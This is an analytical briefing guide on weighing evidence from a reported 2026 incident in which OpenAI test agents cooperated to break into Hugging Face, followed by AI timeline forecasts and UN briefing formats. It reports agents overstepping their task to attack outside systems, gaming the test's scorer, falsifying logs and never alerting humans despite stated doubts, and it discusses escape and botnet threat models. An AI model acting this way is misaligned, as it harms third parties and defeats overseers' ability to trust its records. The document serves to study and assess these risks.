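| Claim | Whose records support it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from OpenAI's test broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's and OpenAI's, separately | Confirmed |
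| About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI's, which METR examined | Checked |
| Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task | OpenAI's, which METR examined | Checked |
| The attack did not alter Hugging Face's public models or software | Hugging Face's | Asserted |
| OpenAI's normal product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | OpenAI's | Asserted |

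The first row gets its grade because two companies investigating separately found the same traces, and neither had much reason to invent them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those login details during its own incident response, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software service and the same outside account.

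A claim graded "asserted" may still be true; the grade means only that nobody other than Hugging Face with access to the records has published a check. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and would risk its business by hiding damage to models that other people download. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content the agents reached consisted of five datasets, apparently all related to the test.

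### Where the accounts differ

One disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that they looked to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But they had read a paper suggesting that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR had an AI system sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts, so the two accounts overlap more than their summaries suggest.

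The disagreement about records is more serious. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which an agent had made the log show something other than what actually ran. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different logs. Until somebody explains the difference, a council should treat the records as mostly reliable but not assume they are complete.

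Early reporting also got wrong what the agents understood. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", based on Hugging Face's reading of the agents' actions. Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning. METR could, and one agent had written, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The first step still applies here, because the written sentence is an observation and the claim that the agent "knew" it was doing wrong is an inference, though METR found similar statements in several runs and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task.

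### How independent was the outside check?

For July, the independent confirmation that Bengio cited to the Council means chiefly METR's report, and its terms deserve a close look.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted computing credits, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates under study and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had itself listed these among the things an investigation should establish, while accepting that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

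METR's access did improve. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 more from a broader search, with some overlap. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good test of whether a company has handed over a fair selection, and other investigators could copy it.

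Nobody could read more than a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR says these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and might have misled the researchers without anyone noticing. The broad findings are probably still right, because the researchers also read excerpts themselves and the victim's records show an attack on this scale, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

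Like every outside evaluator, METR has a conflict of interest because it needs companies to invite it back. It also admits that this affected judgement calls during editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-accident investigators don't have this problem, since the law in most countries entitles them to the wreckage and recordings.

### Has anyone seen it twice?

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the July attack at least twice, so an official who counted entries would count the same breach more than once. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the attack to an unknown agent, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes it again after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Software wrote both summaries.

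Real replication requires running the test again. No outsider can do that with the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but the best evidence about the model is now a fixed set of old records.

Similar events elsewhere help fill the gap. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing, which METR cites as evidence that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards. Agents have therefore left their test environments at more than one company, but there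 is only one known case so far of an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called the July attack the first known incident of its kind. Earlier ones may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were responsible.

### What the agents can do and what they tend to do

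In July, AI agents working together without human direction found unknown software flaws and got deep into the live systems of a company that was defending itself. This shows that agents have the ability to do so about as clearly as a single event can.

Tendency is harder to judge, and the answer depends on which agents are counted. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 used the message board, so most had no part in the attack. But of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many expressed ethical doubts in their reasoning, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

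Statistically, the 700 attackers in July are closer to one observation of a group than to hundreds of observations of individuals, because nearly all of them ran on the same model, read the same messages and took assignments from each other. A second group might instead have followed the agent that refused.

Government institutes can measure tendency better, because they can run the same scenario many times with agents that cannot influence one another. If an agent attacks something outside its task in 3 runs out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%. Both results are 30%, but a minister would be right to act differently on each, so an institute's summary should give the number of runs. It should also state what the agents were told to do, which safeguards were on, and whether the targets were real or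 simulated.

### Do the conditions match real use?

OpenAI stresses that its test differed from its products, since the safeguards were off and some agents were allowed far more reasoning than any customer gets. The tasks also played a part, as no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. When OpenAI later reran this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold.

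If the result holds up, it is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so for a security council. Laboratories run their most capable models internally before adding the product safeguards, and the July events occurred in that setting. People also often ask models to do things that cannot be done. An attacker who stole or built a model would run it without the safeguards.

OpenAI's account of the causes supports the same conclusion. It reports that cheating and probing of off-limits systems increased during the training runs behind the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. Only OpenAI can see the training records, so the claim gets the lowest grade. Still, a company gains little by admitting that its training sometimes rewarded misbehavior, so the admission is easier to believe than the claim of a hundredfold improvement.

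### What July shows about loss of control

The incident fell short of loss of control. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The models were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all use of the research model. Both companies spent time and money rebuilding servers, but on a scale comparable to recovery from an ordinary hack.

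Nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack while it was happening. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service.

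The July attack is good evidence that developers can go days without noticing what their agents are doing, and that agents can cooperate in ways nobody planned. It provides little evidence about whether agents would resist a determined shutdown, because nobody tried one until the attack was over. The agents also showed no sign of a long-term aim, and on METR's reading they were trying to get a passing mark.

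Some findings would make this judgement more alarming:

- agents that keep running on computers their developer cannot reach
- the same behaviour in an ordinary product with its safeguards on
- proof that agents had deleted the records of what they did

The evidence would become less alarming if an outside body reproduced OpenAI's hundredfold result, or if newer models, given impossible tasks and a message board, mostly reported the problem to a person. Forecasts of how quickly any of this might change need their own checks.

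### How assessments go wrong

The most common weakness is dependence on the company, and METR's terms are a fairly mild example. A developer that had not already been publicly embarrassed might have offered two days and 285 transcripts and nothing more.

AI systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and the usual worry is that they behave well because of it. In July the agents behaved badly for a related reason. Their reasoning included many guesses about the scorer, and the attempts METR saw to falsify logs were aimed at the scorer, not at human readers. In both cases, the test partly measures how the system responds to being tested.

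Test scores can also stop measuring ability. If 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are impossible, an honest agent cannot score above 78%, and two models that both reach that ceiling may differ greatly in ability. The test's designers think that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no intended solution. If they are right, models have been credited with solving some tasks that have no legitimate solution. This is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers. METR points out that agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had worked out on the first night. Those agents were in fact very good at hacking, but a briefing would have been wrong to present a perfect score as proof of it.

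A source's interests can also affect its account. Each party drew a lesson from the events of July that suited it. OpenAI described a rare combination of circumstances and urged organisations to use more AI, which it sells, in their defences. Hugging Face advised defenders to keep an open model ready. METR called its investigation an excellent precedent for investigations by outsiders. They may all be right, but an official can allow for a source's interests by asking what it would have said if the facts had been different, and by giving extra weight to admissions that hurt it.

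Governments have interests as well. Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese, and thought this would have caused an international crisis, even though the server records would have been the same. If an assessment changes when an official swaps the name of the country, it depends partly on something other than the evidence.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball. German intelligence held him, and American analysts could not properly question him. The nuclear case relied on a purchase of aluminium tubes, which specialists at the US Energy Department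 thought were probably for ordinary rockets. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented both claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

Under the grades used here, the claim about the laboratories was an assertion, but it looked confirmed because many reports repeated it. Analysts also drew inferences from other inferences without accounting for the added uncertainty. The same can happen with AI. Suppose an agent has broken out of a test. Analysts might infer that it would probably do so again, then that copies of it are probably already at large, and then that those copies are probably hiding. If each inference is 70% likely given what precedes it, the probability that all three are true is only about 34%.

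The worst error was to treat missing evidence as proof of concealment. When inspectors found nothing, some officials concluded that Iraq was hiding things well. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a sufficiently capable system might erase the evidence of what it did. METR could not rule out that agents had falsified records too skilfully for anyone to notice. But the falsifications it did find were crude. It reasoned that if agents had progressed from crude falsifications to perfect ones, there should also be some of middling quality, and it looked for these and found none.

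## How much time governments have

Amodei told the Council in September that AI could barely write a line of code four years ago and now writes most of Anthropic's code. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that if this progress continued for another year or two, perhaps less, it would produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. He means a huge number of AI systems working together, each better than leading human experts. Governments can learn from this forecast roughly when Amodei expects such systems, but not when the systems might endanger their countries or when they would have to start preparing.

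"How long do we have?" is really four questions:

1. When will AI first have a particular ability?
2. When will that ability become dangerous?
3. How fast will AI improve after that?
4. What is the last date on which preparation can start and still help?

The date an AI ability arrives, the date it becomes dangerous and the last date a government can usefully start to act can be years apart. Suppose a company trains agents that can break into thousands of computers and keep running there. The ability arrives on the day the agents first do this in a test. It becomes dangerous the same day if the agents get out, or some months later if criminals have to wait for a model they can download. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months. If AI improves quickly enough, a defence that works in June may no longer work in December.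 The last useful starting date depends largely on how quickly the government can act, because one that needs a year to pass a law has to start at least a year before the danger.

### What people have predicted

Amodei gave two other timelines in 2026, for different developments. In January he wrote in a long essay that AI might be one to two years away from building its next generation by itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

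Chan and colleagues estimated when long research projects would be automated. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

Other forecasters estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, a term with many definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026 defined it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about a "general AI system" that must also pass robotics tests and a two-hour conversation with people trying to identify it as an AI.

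Sceptics tend not to give dates. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam published the essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

| Who and when | What they are timing | Their answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI that builds its own next generation | Perhaps 1–2 years | The feedback loop keeps strengthening |
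| Amodei to the Council, September 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | 1–2 years, perhaps less | Progress continues as before |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm able to take over the internet | Possibly 6–12 months | Agents gain ability but behave no better |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI that completes research projects lasting months | By mid-2028 | The trend since 2024 continues |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Automation of AI research | 2027 | It is a scenario, one path among several |
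| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | The system passes all the site's tests |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Bengio to the Council, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks | "Real and imminent", with no date | He calls the future uncertain and debated |
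| Naam, September 2026 | An intelligence explosion | No sign of one yet | His reading of OpenAI's research tests |
| Marcus, September 2026 | AGI | Not here yet | His standard for AGI |

Only two rows, Amodei's geniuses and the Institute's AGI, describe roughly the same thing, and their dates are more than 20 years apart. The Institute's standard is somewhat stricter, since a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay its date by years. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

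The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panellist gave that an 80% chance. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), although medians from a panel don't combine exactly. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts can move later as well as earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected a general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026 their forecast had moved more than two years later, even though AI had improved a great deal. Because the forecast moved by more than the 17 months that had passed, a minister relying on it would have expected to have more time left in July 2026 than in February 2025.

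Amodei's newest statement dates from 30 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of news about his essay, he wrote that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. His January estimate covers January 2027 to January 2028, so it has not been proved wrong, and outsiders will soon be able to check it.

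### From sixteen hours to a working month

Much of the case for short estimates rests on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that METR evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in March and found a horizon of at least 16 hours.

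A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. How long those doublings take depends on which trend continues. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days when it used only data from 2024 onward. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project have both put the recent doubling time at around 4 months.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
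|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | About 14 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months | About 24 months | Early 2028 |

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true reading in March was 24 hours, the dates move forward by less than two months on the fastest trend and about four months on the slowest.

Neither extreme is obviously right. The 89-day figure is based on fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result can shift it more. But if companies changed how they trained models around 2024, and progress sped up as a result, the older data don't reflect the current pace.

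The uncertainty grows quickly as the forecast extends. Starting from the same 16 hours, a 7-month doubling time gives tasks of about six weeks by mid-2028, while an 89-day doubling time gives tasks of nearly five years. Chan and colleagues' claim is more cautious than it looks, because they quote the fast recent trend but claim only "several months" for mid-2028, which allows for a large slowdown.

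METR says readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The calculation therefore starts at the limit of what the test can measure, and nobody could use that test in January 2027 to confirm a horizon of 167 hours. Other tests also become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic reports that on a test of reproducing results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the top of the scale within 15 months.

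The length of an AI system's time horizon also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. One system might do a month of accounting without threatening anyone, while another might break into a hospital's computers in 20 minutes. OpenAI's agents did their damage in July within three days, helped by their numbers and cooperation, which tests of single agents don't measure. Succeeding half the time may be enough for an attacker, who can try again, but not for a company that wants to replace its engineers.

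Time horizons also vary across tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

### Why progress might speed up

The shortest estimates assume that AI will do an increasing share of the work of improving AI. The speed of this feedback loop depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which they calculate is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. They allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low.

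The figure depends on some large assumptions. AI systems would have to reach expert level at AI research and cost no more to run than they do now. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers, since the calculation uses all the computing power it has for running models. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate much of each other's work.

The other unknown is how much all that labour achieves. Chan and colleagues use an equation from economics:

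*growth in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software, measured in practice by how little computing power it needs for a given result, and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much discovery speeds up with extra effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more AI researchers, so in the model *E* grows in proportion to *A*.

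Averaged over three subfields of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

That answer is sensitive to *r*. The table varies *r*, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

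| Value of *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | About 9 months |
| 1.39, the average used above | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 31 months |
| 1 | The same length | Never |
| 0.73 | 21% longer | Never |

The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress slows down. A government told that progress could become "ten times faster in a year and a half" should also know that the same data are consistent with no acceleration.

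Even a low value of *r* would leave governments little time. With *r* at 0.73, software quality would double about three times in the first 17 months after full automation, a roughly eightfold improvement. The debate over *r* is about whether progress would accelerate, but governments could struggle to keep up even if it didn't.

### What could slow it down

The estimates of *r* may be too high. They come from years when companies were buying much more computing power, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computers. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and counting those would raise *r*. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which error is larger.

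Computing power for experiments could still be the bottleneck, since millions of AI researchers would have to share the same machines. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. That works when a computer can check the answer in seconds, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to check one idea.

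Three-month training runs are a particular problem for the 17-month calculation, in which the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months. From then on, most of the improvement would have to come from shorter runs or from upgrading existing models without retraining them from scratch. Both are possible, but nobody has shown how much improvement they can produce.

People may also keep doing some tasks. If a tenth of the work still goes at human speed, the whole can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they say there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation.

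Naam objects more directly that if AI is already speeding up AI research, the results should show it, and he reads OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Flat scores are hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in September, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. They are easier to reconcile with the view of Chan and colleagues that the threshold for an explosion still lies ahead, in which case results could be flat in 2026 and rise sharply later.

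That reply is fair, but it can't work forever. If AI does most of the research at several companies in 2028 and progress is no faster than in 2026, people who expect an explosion should lower their estimates. According to Freedom Bunker, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick was already speaking in September 2026 of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the industry's name for AI improving AI. Such statements are hard to check without the companies' records.

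### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with what happens outside AI companies once AI can do research in general. They argue that AI would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, at the rate of the last century, in less than ten. The argument has four steps:

1. Total human research effort grows slowly, by less than 5% a year.
2. The total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total.
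3. Once AI's share of the work rivals the human share, total research effort therefore starts to grow at close to AI's rate.
4. Much more research effort produces much faster progress.

The second step relied on trends as of early 2025. Companies were increasing the computing power of their largest training runs by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year, and Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training added another factor of three. By the paper's calculation, the combined effect was equivalent to training power growing more than 30-fold a year.

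These trends depend partly on spending. Companies can't multiply their chips and electricity by 4.5 every year indefinitely, so the case is strongest if AI reaches human level before they run out of money or electricity. If the second step holds, the arithmetic of the third seems sound, because a part that grows far faster than the rest of a total eventually determines how fast the total grows.

The fourth step is the weakest. More effort speeds up a field only as much as its slowest necessary stage allows. By the same arithmetic as for AI research, a field can speed up tenfold only if work such as clinical trials and factory construction makes up no more than a tenth of the total, unless researchers can shorten that work too. Running more trials at once helps, but it doesn't shorten a two-year follow-up.

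MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up most, and drug development and particle physics lagging behind. A century of progress in a decade would be an average across these fields. The slower fields should give a security council only limited reassurance, because software for cyberattacks belongs to the fast group.

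The paper illustrates how such a pace would affect decisions by replaying the twentieth century ten times faster. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that a decision in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The comparison overstates how fast a crisis would move when it depends on physical events. Soviet ships would still have needed days to cross the Atlantic, and Robert Kennedy would have had those days to think. A crisis between AI agents on computer networks would not have this physical delay, so it could well run at the faster speed.

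The claim about institutions also holds if the speed-up is much smaller. American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came in, possibly because they have to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. If technology were moving three times faster, that month would bring three months' worth of progress at the old rate. A government can change a notice period more easily than it can fix a shortage of chips, but someone first has to recognize that the notice period is a problem.

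### How soon an ability becomes dangerous

An ability is less dangerous when only one careful laboratory has it than when many people do, but it may spread quickly. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American company's model could design a dangerous virus in January, a government might have until summer before a foreign rival's model could too, and perhaps less time before people could download such a model.

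These lags concern ability, but misuse also requires people who want to cause harm, and often materials and skill. Loss of control requires none of these, because the first agents to have an ability can misuse it themselves while their developer is still testing them.

Amodei's warning about a botnet is of this kind, and he presents it as a possibility. For it to come true, agents would have to become much more capable, behave no better than they did in July, escape their test environment and survive attempts to remove them. The July attack makes the escape easy to believe. Survival would be harder, because frontier models need powerful chips that ordinary hijacked computers lack. The agents would have to rent or steal data-centre capacity, or use smaller models that may be less capable.

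Governments may also learn of a danger only after it has arrived. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the OpenAI agent accessed an Australian health statistics portal on 18 July (The Indian Express put the intrusion in June) and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 54 days later.

Amodei thinks that slowing AI to gain "an extra year or two" before it reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short. In his scenario, self-improvement takes off and runs through six more generations, so the waits add up to 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, close to the extra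 year or two he wants to gain.

### The last useful date

A planner can find the latest date to start a measure by subtracting the time it takes from the date of the danger. The lead times in this table are illustrative, and real ones vary by country. The first two dates come from the earliest end of Amodei's botnet warning and from the forecast by Chan and colleagues. Amodei, Chan and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not present their dates as the start of a catastrophe.

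| Measure and time it takes | If the danger comes in March 2027 | If it comes in June 2028 | If it comes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts at AI companies and data centres, 1 month | February 2027 | May 2028 | 2049 |
| A legal power to stop a dangerous system, 12 months | March 2026 | June 2027 | 2049 |
| A team that can test frontier models, 24 months | March 2025 | June 2026 | 2048 |

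By the end of 2026, three of these dates had already passed. A team started in December 2026 would not be ready when the danger arrives, but it would still be useful if the danger lasts or grows. The contact list is so quick and cheap to make that the forecast hardly matters. Forecasts matter most for slow, expensive measures, because a government has to commit money to them long before anyone can know which forecast was right.

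Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is a little unfair, since governments passed emergency laws within days in 2020, but by then hospitals were already filling up. With AI, the emergency may not be visible until it is too late for a response to help.

Starting too early also causes problems. Preparations go out of date, and a plan written in 2023 for chatbots would have barely covered hundreds of agents sharing a message board. An official who announces a catastrophe for 2027 may find that nobody listens in 2029. Both problems are smaller if the government prepares in ways that are useful under several forecasts, such as employing people who understand the systems, and if officials attach conditions to any date they give.

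### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of these disagreements are about how to define AGI. Marcus could accept every test result for GPT-6 Astra and still deny that it is AGI, because the dispute is over which results should count. The gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute is also partly about definitions, since Metaculus requires robotics and the Forecasting Research Institute covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A government can mostly stay out of such arguments, because an agent that shuts down a power grid does the same damage whether or not it could also practise law.

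Other disagreements are about facts, and more evidence could settle them. METR or another group could build longer tasks to find out which doubling time holds. Companies could reveal how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, information that Chan and colleagues say researchers need to estimate *r* better. Naam and Amodei disagree about whether progress has already sped up, and a year of comparable results would probably show who is closer to the truth.

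Amodei and the Institute's panel disagree mostly about evidence, since they expect to see very different things by 2028. Amodei has a commercial interest in short estimates, but he also sees results before outsiders do. The panel has less at stake and less access, and by the Institute's account it has tended to expect too little progress.

A planner can reasonably infer that AI systems able to do a month of skilled work in some fields may well exist by 2028, since even the slowest of the three trends reaches that point by then. This doesn't establish whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Long forecasts for AGI are little reason to worry less about cyberattacks, because agents have already broken into real systems without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. The main estimates shifted within a single year, so a government that reviews its assumptions only once a year could easily be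 working from the wrong ones.

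## Writing and delivering the briefing

Once officials have checked a warning and estimated how much time there is to respond, they have to explain it to people who may have only ten minutes to hear it. They also have to choose a setting, which determines who hears the warning and whether anyone can ask questions.

### Settings at the United Nations

Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* divides Council meetings into formal public, formal private and informal meetings. Officials with a warning about AI would mostly choose among five formats.

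| Setting | Who takes part | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Council members, briefers and other UN members that ask to speak | Many governments state their positions on the record | It takes hours |
| Briefing | Briefers and usually only Council members, in public | It is shorter and still leaves a record | Most speakers read prepared texts |
| Closed consultations | Council members and usually UN officials | Members can speak frankly and bargain | Affected states without a seat can't attend |
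| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and the states or officials they invite, in private | An affected state can answer questions | It leaves no official record |
| Arria-formula meeting | Anyone the organisers invite, including companies and charities | One member can organise it alone | It usually leaves no record or outcome |

An ambassador who doesn't understand a claim rarely gets to ask about it, either in an open debate or in a meeting where guests speak first and members follow with statements. The open debate of September 2025 ran for just over three hours, according to the recording in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). India has no seat on the Council, but its ambassador spoke in Latvia's open debate in November 2026 and raised the misuse of AI by terrorists, as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of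 AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported. France planned the September 2026 meeting so that the four guests would speak first, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), and the members followed with statements.

In closed consultations, ambassadors can ask basic questions without embarrassing their governments and discuss an unfixed software flaw without revealing it to attackers. The Council normally hears only UN officials there, but it could hear an engineer from the laboratory in a formal private meeting, where it can invite outside experts and still keep the press out. The Council has changed a briefing's format before. It normally heard the monthly briefing on Syria's chemical weapons in closed consultations, but it used an informal interactive dialogue in March 2018 and a formal private meeting in November 2019.

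Arria-formula meetings, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started them in 1992, need the least agreement. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) describes members using them when the Council would not hear a UN official formally. On 19 March 2018, the Council voted down a briefing by the UN human rights chief on Syria, and members immediately held an Arria-formula meeting. These meetings sometimes lead to later decisions. Security Council Report traces a June 2019 resolution on people with disabilities in war to an Arria-formula meeting about six months earlier. Greece, France and South Korea organised an Arria-formula meeting on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

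If a laboratory's agents were running in Germany and Brazil, an informal interactive dialogue would probably be the best format for the first day, since both governments could answer questions even without seats on the Council. A public briefing would make more sense once the servers were off, because until then anyone helping the agents, and any agents with internet access, could use it to learn what the defenders knew.

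### Settings at home

A written intelligence assessment suits a question that several agencies have to answer together. Readers can reread it, and a dissenting agency can explain its reasons in detail, but agreeing on a full assessment can take weeks.

A principals' meeting brings together ministers or their equivalents, usually without the President in the American system. It works well when departments disagree about what to do, because each has to defend its position in front of the others. The best-prepared department can easily steer the discussion, so officials should send the brief round beforehand.

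The leader's daily brief is the fastest way to reach the person who decides. It has room for only a few paragraphs, and its small readership may leave out the officials who would have to carry out the decision. In a fast-moving incident, a short item can go in the morning brief, followed by a principals' meeting that afternoon and a full assessment later. The later versions should state what has changed since the first, as US rules already require for daily crisis reports.

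### What "a fair chance" means

The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 failed within days. US military planners had thought it had about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *Value of Precision*.

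To avoid such misunderstandings, US intelligence agencies now attach number ranges to their words. The scale below comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
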